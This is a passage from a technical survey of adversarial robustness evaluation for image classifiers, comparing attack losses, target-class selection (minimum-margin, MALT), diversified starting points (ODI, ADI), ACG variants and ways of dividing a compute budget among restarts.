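With this denominator, an attack on a low-ranked target can increase its loss by making the model more confident in the true class. Let the logits be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, with the true class first and the target last. The loss is −5/2.5 = −2. Raising the true-class logit alone to 6 increases the loss to −6/3.5, or about −1.71. At the original logits, the loss increases at the same rate whether the attack raises the true-class logit or the target's. This sign error occurs whenever the target ranks below the two highest-scoring wrong classes.

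The formulas also need enough classes. A two-class model has no third logit, so *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) uses a variant without the denominator, which is the margin loss. The paper moved away from cross-entropy after a failed sanity check, in which APGD on cross-entropy did not bring one model's accuracy to zero even with a limit of 255/255 per pixel, which allows any image.

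### The minimum-margin attack

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, set out to get close to AutoAttack's results at a small fraction of its cost. Their attack works as follows:

1. Sort the wrong classes by their probability on the clean image and keep the top three or five.
2. Run 20 steps towards the first class on the list. The loss is the plain logit difference $z_t - z_y$, and the step size follows APGD's rules.
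3. If the model is now wrong, stop. Otherwise go on to the next class on the list.

Shortening the list in step 1 saves time on every image that survives the attack, and stopping at the first success in step 3 saves time on images that break early.

Gao and colleagues tested the shorter list on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, attacking three targets achieved 99.13% of the success of attacking all nine, in 33.58% of the time. On CIFAR-100, three targets achieved 99.49% of the success of all 99, in 3.11% of the time. These times are close to 3/9 and 3/99, as expected if every target on the list gets a full run. Five targets achieved 99.78% of the full list's success on CIFAR-10 and 99.82% on CIFAR-100.

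Adding sequential stopping raised the saving to 76.36% of the all-target time on CIFAR-10 and 98.51% on CIFAR-100. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figures. If a share $s$ of images survives and almost every broken image breaks at the first of $T$ targets, an image needs on average about $1 + s(T-1)$ runs. For three targets and the survival rates in these tests, that is about two runs on CIFAR-10 ($s \approx 0.48$) and one and a half on CIFAR-100 ($s \approx 0.24$), instead of three. Unbroken images therefore account for about three quarters of the runs on CIFAR-10 and about half on CIFAR-100.

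The success percentages look better than they should because they include images that the model misclassifies without any attack. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues count 5,219 of 10,000 images as broken by an attack with nine targets, and they report a robust accuracy of 47.81% for the same attack. These figures add up to all 10,000 images, so the 5,219 must include the clean errors. Three targets left a robust accuracy of 48.23%, so they broke 42 fewer images, which is 0.8% of 5,219. If the model misclassified, say, 1,800 clean images, the nine-target attack would have broken only 3,419, and 42 would be 1.2% of those. The gap in robust accuracy is 0.42 points whether or not clean errors count as successes.

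The claim that the attack takes 3% as long as AutoAttack also needs a correction, because it refers to a version of AutoAttack with untargeted APGD and FAB. The standard suite uses the targeted versions, and Gao and colleagues list that suite separately. The table gives robust accuracy, with the time in seconds in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, 20 steps | 51.14% (60) | 26.45% (60) | 57.68% (166) |
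| Minimum-margin, 3 targets, 20 steps each | 46.69% (126) | 22.98% (91) | 49.15% (332) |
| Minimum-margin, 5 targets, 20 steps each | 46.34% (182) | 22.72% (137) | 48.69% (587) |
| Minimum-margin, 9 targets, 100 steps each | 46.11% (1,421) | 22.53% (746) | 47.29% (4,431) |
| AutoAttack with targeted APGD and FAB | 46.12% (5,970) | 22.53% (2,967) | 47.36% (25,116) |

Attacking three target classes left measured accuracy about half a point higher than the standard suite did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 1.8 points higher on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. That is a good result for 1 to 3% of the time, but the attack is a poor substitute for the suite when two defences differ by less than a point. Nine targets with 100 steps matched the suite with about a quarter of its computation or less. The number of targets mattered more than the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, going from three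 targets to nine at 20 steps lowered accuracy by 0.48 points, while using five times as many steps lowered it by only about another 0.1.

### Plain or rescaled logits

Gao and colleagues chose the plain logit difference after comparing losses under 20-step PGD. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate was 48.27% for cross-entropy, 49.13% for the margin loss and 51.36% for separate logit differences. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. These rates seem to include clean errors, since 48.27% is close to the 48.86% error rate implied by the 51.14% accuracy in the table above. Clean errors are the same for all three losses, so they don't affect the differences between them. Computation does affect the differences, because separate logit differences take one 20-step run per class, up to nine times as much computation as a single run on the margin loss.

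A second test keeps the separate targets and changes only how the loss scales the logit difference. Each row below gives the number of CIFAR-10 test images that the model misclassifies after the attack.

| What divides $z_t - z_y$ | Images broken | Broken only by this loss, not by plain logits | Broken only by plain logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain logits) | 5,219 | – | – |
| Softmax: difference of probabilities instead of logits | 5,172 | 4 | 51 |
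| $z_y$ | 5,165 | 5 | 59 |
| $z_y + z_t$ | 5,165 | 5 | 59 |
| Highest logit minus lowest | 5,121 | 3 | 101 |
| Targeted DLR | 5,078 | 2 | 143 |
| Sigmoid of each logit, then the difference | 4,820 | 1 | 400 |

The third and fourth rows are identical because both losses depend only on the ratio $z_t / z_y$ and increase with it. Wherever the logits involved are positive, the two losses' gradients therefore have the same signs, and PGD takes the same path. The table thus compares six different attacks, not seven.

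Targeted DLR broke 141 fewer images than plain logits and only two that plain logits did not. DLR's denominator may be part of the reason, since most of the nine targets start below the two highest-scoring wrong classes. But the test used steps of 0.003, which is too small for a 20-step run. Increasing the step size to 2/255 lowered accuracy under the nine-target attack on plain logits from 47.81% to 46.43%, which is about the same as the difference between plain logits and DLR. A better-tuned attack may well shrink the gap between the two losses.

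Longer runs do suggest that the difference between the losses shrinks. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024; not the group that built the denoising networks) ran APGD-T with 100 steps for each of nine targets on ten leading CIFAR-10 models in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They tested three losses (targeted DLR, the plain logit difference and the difference of probabilities) and combined each version with their own untargeted attack. On every model, the three combined results were within 0.06 points of each other. The untargeted attack had already broken most of the images, which hides some of the difference between the losses.

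In untargeted runs the loss matters more. Xie and colleagues ran 100-step PGD and APGD on 29 adversarially trained models, maximizing the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class. This probability margin gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model. On ImageNet it was 1.22 points lower on average than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss. Gao and colleagues had ranked the same rescaling below plain logits. The two results do not conflict, because an untargeted run has to find its own target. The gradient of the probability margin is

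$$p_y\, \nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\, \nabla(\log p_{\max}),$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the strongest wrong class. The first term is the cross-entropy gradient, which spreads its effort over all the wrong classes, and the second concentrates on one. With a fixed target there is nothing to gain from the first term.

DLR did badly in the ImageNet part of this test. With 100-step PGD, it left accuracy higher than plain cross-entropy did on eight of eleven models, and higher than the margin loss did on all eleven.

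DLR helps mainly on models with masked gradients, which are rare among the leading defences. Croce and Hein ran untargeted APGD on 43 models from published defences, several of them broken. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better. The gradient of the probability margin, like that of cross-entropy, vanishes as $p_y$ approaches 1. DLR is the safer choice for an unknown defence, but plain logits do at least as well on ordinary adversarially trained models.

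### When the reachable class ranks low

The clean-image ranking can leave out the only class that the model can be made to predict. Suppose the model is linear inside the ball, so that $w_t - w_y$ is the gradient of the logit difference. Moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the best direction raises the difference by $\varepsilon \lVert w_t - w_y \rVert_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute values. If the ball stays within the valid pixel range, class $t$ is therefore reachable when

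$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert w_t - w_y \rVert_1} < \varepsilon.$$

The ranking uses only the numerator, so it places a class that trails by 1 and gains at a rate of 1 ahead of a class that trails by 3 and gains at a rate of 6, even though the first class is twice as far away.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses this idea to choose targets. MALT takes the 100 classes with the highest logits on the clean image, computes the gradient of each logit, and divides each logit gap by the norm of the gradient difference. It then runs APGD with the targeted DLR loss on the nine classes with the smallest ratios. The paper's proof for linear models uses Euclidean distance, although its tests limit the change per pixel. The scoring adds 100 backward passes per image, which is small compared with nine runs of 100 steps.

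On ImageNet, MALT targeted classes that ranked 18th and 52nd on the clean image, which APGD-T never tries, and broke images that AutoAttack had failed to break. Such images were rare. Compared with AutoAttack, MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 points on four CIFAR-100 models and by 0.02 to 0.06 points on five ImageNet models. That is at most seven of 10,000 test images per model on CIFAR-100 and one to three of 5,000 on ImageNet. MALT also broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and it ran about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet. More of its successes came from the first target on the list, which makes stopping early more useful.

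Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the top 100 left one model's accuracy unchanged at 59.84%. This supports the shortlist of 100, but the attack still made only nine runs per image, so it doesn't show that attacks on the other classes would fail. Gao and colleagues tested this more directly on CIFAR-100. Attacking three target classes achieved 99.49% of the success of attacking all 99, and about 99.5% of the success of attacking nine, so the remaining 90 classes can have added almost nothing. They tested only one small network, with 20-step runs.

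Another remedy is to rank the classes on an image that is already under attack. Gao and colleagues tried this with their three-target attack, using either a single gradient step or a 20-step PGD run to produce the image for the ranking:

| Dataset | Ranked on the clean image | After one gradient step | After 20-step PGD | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.23% | 48.05% | 47.92% | 47.81% |
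| SVHN | 52.45% | 52.07% | 51.97% | 51.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.92% | 23.63% | 23.57% | 23.51% |

They call the improvement limited and recommend ranking classes on the clean image, which needs no extra computation. The results in the table are more favorable to re-ranking than that. One extra gradient evaluation closed 43% of the gap to nine targets on CIFAR-10, 62% on SVHN and 71% on CIFAR-100, in an attack that uses up to 60 evaluations per image. The full PGD run closed 74 to 85% of the gap, but it uses 20 evaluations on every image, about as many as attacking two more targets on the half of the CIFAR-10 images that survive. With nine targets, re-ranking made no difference on any of the three datasets, even CIFAR-100, where it could have brought in new classes.

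Choosing the target partway through also helped an attack that doesn't use gradients. *Opportunistic Target Selection* applied this method to Square Attack, the random search attack in AutoAttack, on a ResNet-50 with a limit of 15,000 iterations. With cross-entropy loss, the success rate rose from 85.0% to 98.0%, compared with 99.0% for an attack given the best target in advance. With margin loss, it stayed at 98.7%, because that loss already follows the highest-scoring wrong class at every step.

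The 2024 figures from Melamed and colleagues appear to be the latest measurement of what nine targets miss on datasets with many classes. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated it on newer models or attacked all 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so MALT's extra successes give only a lower limit on what nine targets miss.

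## Starting points that differ in the model's output

MultiTargeted needs at least one run for every class on its list. In 2020, Tashiro and colleagues proposed output-diversified initialization (ODI) to reach different classes without a list. Every run uses the same loss, but a few preparatory steps first move the image to a point where the logits differ clearly from those at other starting points. The uniform random starts used in ordinary restarts barely change the logits.

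### Why random starts give similar logits

A random start moves thousands of pixel values, some up and some down, and their effects on any one logit mostly cancel. A linear approximation shows how little remains. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of logit $z_i$ at the original picture, so that a change $\delta$ shifts the logit by about $g_i \cdot \delta$. If every entry of $\delta$ is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the shift has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert_2 / \sqrt{3}$. An attacker who gives every entry the sign of the gradient shifts the logit by $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert_1$, which is larger by a factor of

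$$\sqrt{3}\;\frac{\lVert g_i \rVert_1}{\lVert g_i \rVert_2}.$$

If all gradient entries have the same size, this factor is $\sqrt{3D}$ for a picture with $D$ pixel values, which is 96 for CIFAR-10 and 672 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture. Real gradients are uneven, which lowers the factor (to about 77 on CIFAR-10 if the entries follow a normal distribution), but a random start still typically shifts a logit by only one or two percent of what the attacker could achieve.

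Tashiro and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network they had adversarially trained. They generated ten starting points for each of 100 test images and measured the average distance between the logit vectors. The distance was 0.38 for uniform random starts and 6.41 for ODI, about 17 times as much. Two steps of ordinary PGD, which take as much computation as ODI, raised it only to 0.43. All ten PGD runs maximize the same loss from nearly the same logits, so they change the logits in nearly the same way.

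For one test picture, the starting losses also varied more with ODI. The margin loss was around −1 at all 100 uniform starts and at 100 points reached by two PGD steps, while the ODI points covered a much wider range. At the end of the attack, after 20 steps in total, the runs that began with ODI still had more varied losses than ordinary PGD runs.

### How ODI chooses a starting point

ODI draws a weight for every class, $w = (w_1, \dots, w_K)$, each uniform between −1 and 1. It then moves the picture so as to raise the weighted sum of logits, $w \cdot z(x)$, which pushes up the classes with positive weights and pushes down those with negative weights. One restart works as follows:

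1. Pick a random point in the perturbation ball and draw $w$.
2. Take two steps of the form
$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^k}\,(w \cdot z(x^k)))\big), \qquad \eta = \varepsilon.$$
3. Run PGD from the resulting point. Tashiro and colleagues use the margin loss.
4. For the next restart, draw a new $w$.

The original formula also scales the gradient to length one. This makes no difference when the attack uses only the gradient's sign, but it matters for attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, where ODI leaves out the sign function. Each ODI step takes one gradient evaluation, the same as a PGD step.

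The large step size makes the result depend almost entirely on $w$. Suppose the random point puts the earlier pixel, with an original value of 100 and an allowed range of 92 to 108, at 95. If the gradient is positive both times, the first step takes the pixel to 103 and the second to 111, which the projection cuts back to 108. Two steps of size $\varepsilon$ cover the full width of the ball, so any pixel whose gradient keeps its sign ends at an edge, wherever it began.

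Tashiro and colleagues also tried 4, 8 and 16 steps with step sizes from $\varepsilon/8$ to $\varepsilon$, always keeping the total distance at $2\varepsilon$ or more. Mean accuracy ranged only from 44.42% to 44.47% across the ten settings.

### One direction in a three-class example

Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values and its true class, A, has a fixed logit of 2. The first half of the pixel values affects only class B, whose logit is 1 on the clean image and can move by up to 0.8 either way. The second half affects only class C, whose logit is 0.5 and can move by up to 2. An attack can therefore raise C's logit to 2.5, which is above A's, but can raise B's only to 1.8.

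Under a uniform random start, C's logit has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 and B's about 0.01. C would have to gain half a point on B to take the lead, which is about 16 standard deviations. In practice, then, every random restart on the margin loss climbs towards B and fails. ODI changes the class that leads at the start:

| Starting point | $z_A$ | $z_B$ | $z_C$ | Margin loss at the start | Result of the run |
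|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 2 | about 1 | about 0.5 | about −1 | climbs B to 1.8 and stops |
| ODI, $w = (0.3, -0.6, 0.8)$ | 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | already misclassified |
| ODI, $w = (-0.9, 0.7, -0.2)$ | 2 | 1.8 | −1.5 | −0.2 | no further progress |

The third start fails although its weights look sensible for an attack, with a negative weight on the true class and a positive one on the strongest competitor. In this example, an ODI run succeeds only when $w_C$ is positive, which happens in half of all draws. One run therefore succeeds with probability 50%, and at least one of five succeeds with probability 96.9%. A run on cross-entropy would also succeed here, because it raises both wrong classes at once and the pixel changes that raise one do not hinder the other.

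### Results at equal cost

Tashiro and colleagues tested ODI on three adversarially trained networks, two from Mądry and colleagues and the ImageNet network with denoising blocks from Xie and colleagues. Both attacks used 20 restarts on the margin loss. To keep the amount of computation equal, they replaced two PGD steps in each run with the two ODI steps.

| Dataset | Allowed change per pixel | Evaluations per image | Robust accuracy, uniform starts | Robust accuracy, ODI |
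|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 800 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 400 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 1,000 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

Starting points that differ in the model's output broke 161 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 12 more of the 1,000 ImageNet test images. On MNIST they broke ten more, which is not far above the variation between repeated trials. Tashiro and colleagues suggest this is because the MNIST network is closer to linear, so diverse pixels already give fairly diverse logits.

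A single ODI run can be worse than a single run from a uniform start, because the one direction it draws may be useless, as in the third row of the example. ODI overtakes uniform starts once there are enough restarts for at least one direction to be useful. It therefore suits attacks with many restarts better than quick tests with a single run.

The comparison on six further CIFAR-10 defences separates the effect of more runs from that of better starts. Going from one PGD run to 20 with uniform starts lowered measured accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Replacing those uniform starts with ODI lowered it by another 0.8 to 17 points, and on each defence this drop was two to six times as large as the one from the 19 extra runs. ODI also reversed the order of the two defences that looked best under ordinary PGD. The leader fell from 61.93% to 57.43%, while the runner-up fell only from 60.77% to 59.93%.

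### The sixty-fold saving over MultiTargeted

With more steps and a tuned step-size schedule, ODI also matched the strongest published attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Each of its 20 runs took ten ODI steps and then 140 PGD steps, whose size started at the full 8/255 and shrank tenfold after each third of the run. Robust accuracy fell to 44.00%, against 44.03% for the attack of Gowal and colleagues.

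Tashiro and colleagues describe this in their introduction as a 50-fold saving in computation. Their table gives 150 × 20 = 3,000 gradient evaluations per image for ODI and 1,000 × 180 = 180,000 for MultiTargeted, a ratio of 60. The true ratio is probably about 67, because the 44.03% figure belongs to PGD+MT, which takes 11% more computation than MultiTargeted alone, or about 200,000 evaluations.

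However, the ratio is little evidence of which method uses each gradient evaluation better. Gowal and colleagues chose a very large budget to find as many adversarial examples as possible, and Tashiro and colleagues did not run MultiTargeted with 3,000 evaluations. Most of the 180,000 evaluations may have been unnecessary, since Robey and colleagues later came close to AutoAttack's results with 270 per image.

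The reduction in evaluations was much smaller on MNIST, where the tuned attack used 50 ODI steps and 950 steps of the Adam optimizer in each of 1,000 runs. It reduced accuracy to 88.13% with a million evaluations per image, compared with 88.21% for tuned PGD with 1.8 million.

A fairer comparison uses both methods as starting procedures. MultiTargeted corresponds to a $w$ with 1 for the target, −1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Tashiro and colleagues replaced the random directions with these and left the rest of the equal-compute test unchanged. Robust accuracy was 89.95% on MNIST, 44.33% on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% on ImageNet, slightly lower than with ODI in all three cases. Starting steps that aim at an error already move the input toward misclassification before the main attack begins.

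The order changed when Tashiro and colleagues started a different attack, Carlini–Wagner, from these points. This attack searches for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that causes an error. On ImageNet, the average smallest change found in ten restarts was 1.32 from ODI starts, 1.58 from random starts and 2.30 from MultiTargeted starts. Tashiro and colleagues attribute the worse result from MultiTargeted starts to their narrower set of directions, since every one leads away from the true class. ODI does not need the true label, which also makes it usable in attacks that use gradients from a substitute model.

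### Learning which directions work

ODI draws $w$ without regard to the model under attack. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, examined whether successful attacks began with particular kinds of $w$. They ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defended CIFAR-10 models and averaged the weights $w$ over the runs that ended in an error. These averages would all be close to zero if the direction made no difference, but they were not, and the pattern differed from model to model.

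On most models, the wrong class that the model ended up predicting had a positive average weight and the true class a slightly negative one, as expected. Two groups of models differed. In the first, both classes had positive weights, so the successful runs had begun by pushing the model toward the correct answer. In the second, the true class had a positive weight and the wrong class a negative one, the opposite of what an attack seems to need. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in both groups.

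The *Supplementary Material for "Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack"* also shows how ODI reaches different classes. For 12 models, it reports the average weight that $w$ gave to the class the model finally predicted, with successes grouped by that class's rank on the clean image. Eight of the 12 models fit the expected pattern. On these eight, the average weight was only 0.01 to 0.29 when an image ended in its highest-ranked wrong class, so runs reach this class with little help from $w$. When an image ended in the second-ranked wrong class, the average was 0.40 to 0.54. A uniform weight averages 0.5 if one keeps only the positive draws, so a run seldom ended in the second-ranked class unless $w$ had pushed it up first. The averages for the lowest-ranked classes are erratic, probably because few images ended there.

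The same tables show how strong the unexpected patterns are. On a defence called Interpolation, the true class has an average weight of 0.22 to 0.31, depending on the final class. On Feature Scatter it is only 0.03 to 0.11. On Regularization, the final class has a negative average weight, between −0.07 and −0.18. A fourth model, MMA, is listed with Interpolation and Feature Scatter, but its true class has a positive average weight for some final classes and a negative one for others, so it hardly fits that group.

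Liu and colleagues turned these observations into a method called adaptive direction initialization (ADI). The first restart is ordinary ODI, and the attack keeps the set $W$ of directions that led to an error. For each class $c$ it then computes the sign of the summed weights:

$$\kappa_c = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{w \in W} w_c\Big).$$

In later restarts the attack draws a new direction in three parts:

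- The weight of the true class is uniform between −0.5 and 0.1 if $\kappa_y$ is negative, and between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive.
- One other class, chosen at random, gets a weight of 0.8 with the sign of its own $\kappa$.
- All remaining classes get weights between −1 and 1, as in ODI.

This requires no extra gradient evaluations, because the attack reuses weights it has already drawn. On a typical adversarially trained model, where $\kappa$ is negative for the true class and positive for the others, ADI produces roughly a MultiTargeted direction with added noise. On a model like Interpolation, ADI learns to raise the true class's output first, which MultiTargeted never does.

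### The ablation

Liu and colleagues tested the learned signs by comparing ADI with ODI and with a version of ADI that reverses every adaptive direction. Each attack used five restarts of 30 attack steps. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Defence | Reversed directions | Random directions (ODI) | Adaptive directions (ADI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 60.00% | 59.91% | 59.73% |
| RST | 59.81% | 59.80% | 59.63% |
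| Proxy | 59.65% | 59.40% | 59.22% |
| HYDRA | 57.47% | 57.36% | 57.26% |
| MART | 56.86% | 56.58% | 56.48% |
| Pre-training | 55.48% | 55.11% | 54.96% |
| Self-adaptive | 53.59% | 53.48% | 53.33% |
| Feature Scatter | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Sensible | 41.14% | 37.95% | 37.19% |
| Interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Regularization | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

The order was the same on all 11 models, with adaptive directions best and reversed ones worst. On the first seven models, ADI improved on ODI by 0.10 to 0.18 points, or 10 to 18 images. That gap is about as large as the variation Tashiro and colleagues saw between repeated ODI attacks, so the result on one model would prove little. The agreement across all 11 models is better evidence, since 11 coin flips have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of all landing heads.

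Reversing the directions did surprisingly little harm to the attack on these seven models, at most 0.37 points compared with ODI. Evidently, the PGD steps that follow can undo a bad start. A bad start did far more harm on the models where Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking. Reversal raised measured accuracy by 13 points on Interpolation and 15 on Regularization, and ADI beat ODI by more than two points on both.

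These are also the models on which neither method came close to the true value. ADI left an accuracy of 40.01% on Interpolation and 7.75% on Regularization, where AutoAttack's results were 36.45% and 1.35%. On the first seven models, by contrast, ADI came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack. Better starting points thus help most on masked models, but they do not remove the masking. (The full attack of Liu and colleagues also discards images that seem hopeless, and with that addition it did slightly better than AutoAttack.)

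### What each method can miss

MultiTargeted can miss a class that its list leaves out, whereas ODI has no list and favours classes at random. With ten classes, a particular wrong class has a one in nine chance of getting the largest weight among the wrong classes in each draw, so the chance that it never does in 20 restarts is $(8/9)^{20}$, or about 9%. With 1,000 classes the chance is 98%. A class can become the leading one without having the largest weight, as the averages above show, but on ImageNet 20 random directions can favour only a small fraction of the possible targets. An ODI run on the margin loss may also drift back to the class that led on the clean image, because its target isn't fixed.

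Unlike ODI, MultiTargeted is unlikely to find an error if the path to it first passes through points where the true class's score rises. Its starting points are drawn uniformly in pixel space, so all runs for the same target start from nearly identical logits, and they all push away from the true class from the first step.

Liu and colleagues' results on Feature Scatter fit this explanation. With five restarts of 100 steps, MultiTargeted with three targets left 50.92% accuracy, only slightly better than ordinary PGD's 52.98%, while ODI followed by PGD left 38.56%. On three other defences, where the effect was smaller, ODI was still 0.5 to 0.8 points better than MultiTargeted. However, five restarts are few for MultiTargeted, and three targets cover only a third of the wrong classes. Tashiro and colleagues' test, in which targeted starts did slightly better, used 20 restarts, enough to try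 all nine wrong classes twice.

Adding ADI to MultiTargeted lowered accuracy on all four defences in this test, but ADI with ordinary PGD lowered it further on each. On RLPE, for instance, accuracy was 60.11% with ADI and MultiTargeted and 59.61% with ADI and ordinary PGD. A likely reason is that MultiTargeted's fixed target often differs from the class whose score the starting steps have just raised, so the run first has to reverse those steps.

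### Diversity within a single run

An attack can also vary the logits without restarting. The ACG attack (Yamamura et al., 2022) often switches target classes during a run, and a single run of it beat five runs of APGD on many of the 64 models tested.

One of their experiments suggests that the early steps decide where a run ends up. The step size started at $2\varepsilon$, and they switched between ACG's directions and plain gradient directions when it reached a set value. Using ACG's directions only until the step size first fell to $\varepsilon$ gave a success rate of 55.77%, the same as using them throughout. Using plain gradients first and ACG's directions afterwards gave only 50.85%, close to APGD's 49.67%. ACG's first phase seems to work like ODI's starting steps, by moving the image a long way before the search settles down.

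Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that the coefficient by which ACG multiplies the previous direction was usually below 10 but sometimes jumped to about 500. When it jumps, the new gradient has almost no influence and the attack repeats its last move. Their later version of ACG, called ReACG, recomputes an oversized coefficient from gradients scaled to length one and keeps the new value if it is smaller. It also first checks the step size after 43% of the run instead of 22%.

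ReACG moved further between steps than ACG and changed its target class more often. On ten ImageNet models, a ReACG run with the margin loss reduced robust accuracy by 0.46 to 0.96 points more than APGD and 0.10 to 0.34 points more than ACG. ReACG was less successful on models that combine two networks, and APGD was stronger against those models on CIFAR-10. The paper does not compare ReACG with ODI using the same amount of computation, so it is still unclear whether one long, varied run is better than several short ones.

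### Random starts on newer models

Tests from 2025 mostly confirm that random starts in pixel space add little. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes an adversarial training method that reuses old adversarial examples, reports only a nominal fall in accuracy when 40-step PGD gets more random restarts. The paper takes this as a sign that the attack is near its limit and that gradient masking is absent, but neither conclusion follows. More uniform starts also made little difference on the six defences Tashiro and colleagues tested, changing accuracy by less than a point on five of them, yet ODI found between 84 and 450 more errors on each of those five.

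*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis et al.) compares AutoAttack with and without random starts on four CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images, so 0.1 percentage points is one image. Without random starts, the attacks begin at the clean image. On two convolutional networks, the full suite had the same success rate either way. On XCiT, a network that uses transformer-style attention, untargeted APGD did slightly worse with a random start (40.0% against 40.3%). On the fourth model, which relies on gradient masking, it did better with a random start (65.6% against 64.3%), but the advantage vanished once Square Attack had run. Adding the targeted attack APGD-T raised the success rate on the other three models by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

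Restarts can matter more on other models. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, three random starts raised attack success in tests on vision transformers and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, tried many more starts per image. Their PGD begins at the clean image and uses a fixed step size, so a run that returns to an earlier point will keep repeating the same loop. One version of the attack stops when this happens, and another jumps to a random point and continues until it has used 500 steps. On four of seven CIFAR models, failed runs began to repeat after 35 to 44 steps on average, so 500 steps allow roughly a dozen starts. The jumps lowered robust accuracy on these four models by 0.25 to 0.34 points.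 On two others, the attack hardly ever jumped because runs rarely repeated, and robust accuracy changed by 0.03 points or less.

All these runs used cross-entropy, and the jumps found only a small part of the adversarial examples missed with that loss. Yamamura and colleagues (2024) also tested one of the four models, a large CIFAR-100 network with a clean accuracy of 75.22%. Doldo and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47.85% on it with random jumps, while Yamamura and colleagues measured 43.84% with a single APGD run on the margin loss and 43.47% with ReACG. Doldo and colleagues report only marginal differences between cross-entropy and DLR in APGD, but their APGD result with cross-entropy on this network was 48.41%, 4.6 points above the 43.83% that Yamamura and colleagues obtained with DLR.

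## Dividing a fixed budget among restarts and images

Better targets and starting points raise the chance that a single run succeeds, but a tester must still decide how to divide the gradient evaluations among images and runs. A test uses at most the number of images times the runs per image times the steps per run, so 20 runs of 100 steps on 10,000 images can take 20 million evaluations. These numbers can change during the test, since easy images need few runs and a tester can give up on images that look hopeless.

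### More steps or more restarts

Extra steps help a run whose loss is still rising when it ends, while a new run helps when the old one is stuck. Let $p(N)$ be the chance that a run of $N$ steps breaks a given image. Two runs of $N$ steps cost as much as one run of $2N$ steps, so doubling the length is worthwhile only if

$$p(2N) > 1 - (1 - p(N))^2.$$

If 50 steps succeed 10% of the time, 100 steps must succeed more than 19% of the time to be the better purchase.

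The best run length differs between images. Suppose the budget is 1,000 evaluations per image, and a run has a 10% chance of breaking image A in 25 steps and a 25% chance in 100 steps. The chance that at least one run succeeds is then 98.5% with forty short runs and 94.4% with ten long ones. Image B also breaks 25% of the time in 100 steps but never in 25, so the short runs always fail and the ten long runs again have a 94.4% chance of success.

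Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of only three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network. On defended models, most of the images that PGD broke also took few steps compared with the limit, but some took thousands. It therefore makes sense to start with short runs on every image and keep longer runs for the images they fail to break.

### Stopping runs that cannot change the result

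Once an attack has broken an image, further steps on that image cannot change robust accuracy. An image that breaks with probability $p$ per run, under a limit of $R$ runs, uses on average

$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^R}{p}$$

runs if the tester stops at the first success. With a limit of ten, that is two runs for $p = 0.5$, eight for $p = 0.05$ and all ten for $p = 0$. Stopping early thus frees most of the computation on easy images and none on images that never break. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in three common attack libraries does not check for success during a run and always takes every step.

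An attack can save steps by ending a failed run once it starts to loop, since it would only revisit points that have already failed to fool the model. Suppose a pixel is at its maximum allowed value of 108 and the step size is 2. The gradient may push the value down to 106, back up to 108, then down again. When all the pixels are in such a loop, the run can end.

To detect loops, the attack stores a short numerical fingerprint of each point and compares each new point's fingerprint with the stored ones. This reduced the number of steps by up to 96% without changing the measured robust accuracy, with the largest saving on ImageNet. The method doesn't work with APGD or Adam, because their next step depends on earlier steps as well as the current point.

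### A worked example with three groups of images

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly. Of these, 400 are easy to attack, and each run on one succeeds with probability 0.5. Another 100 are hard, and each run on one succeeds with probability 0.05. The other 500 have no adversarial example, so the true robust accuracy is 50%. The budget is 5,000 runs of equal length.

Running the attack five times on every image breaks 387.5 easy images and 22.6 hard ones on average. Stopping at the first success allows up to seven runs per image within the same budget, and the attack then breaks 396.9 easy images and 30.2 hard ones on average. The 500 unbreakable images use 3,500 of the 4,897 runs.

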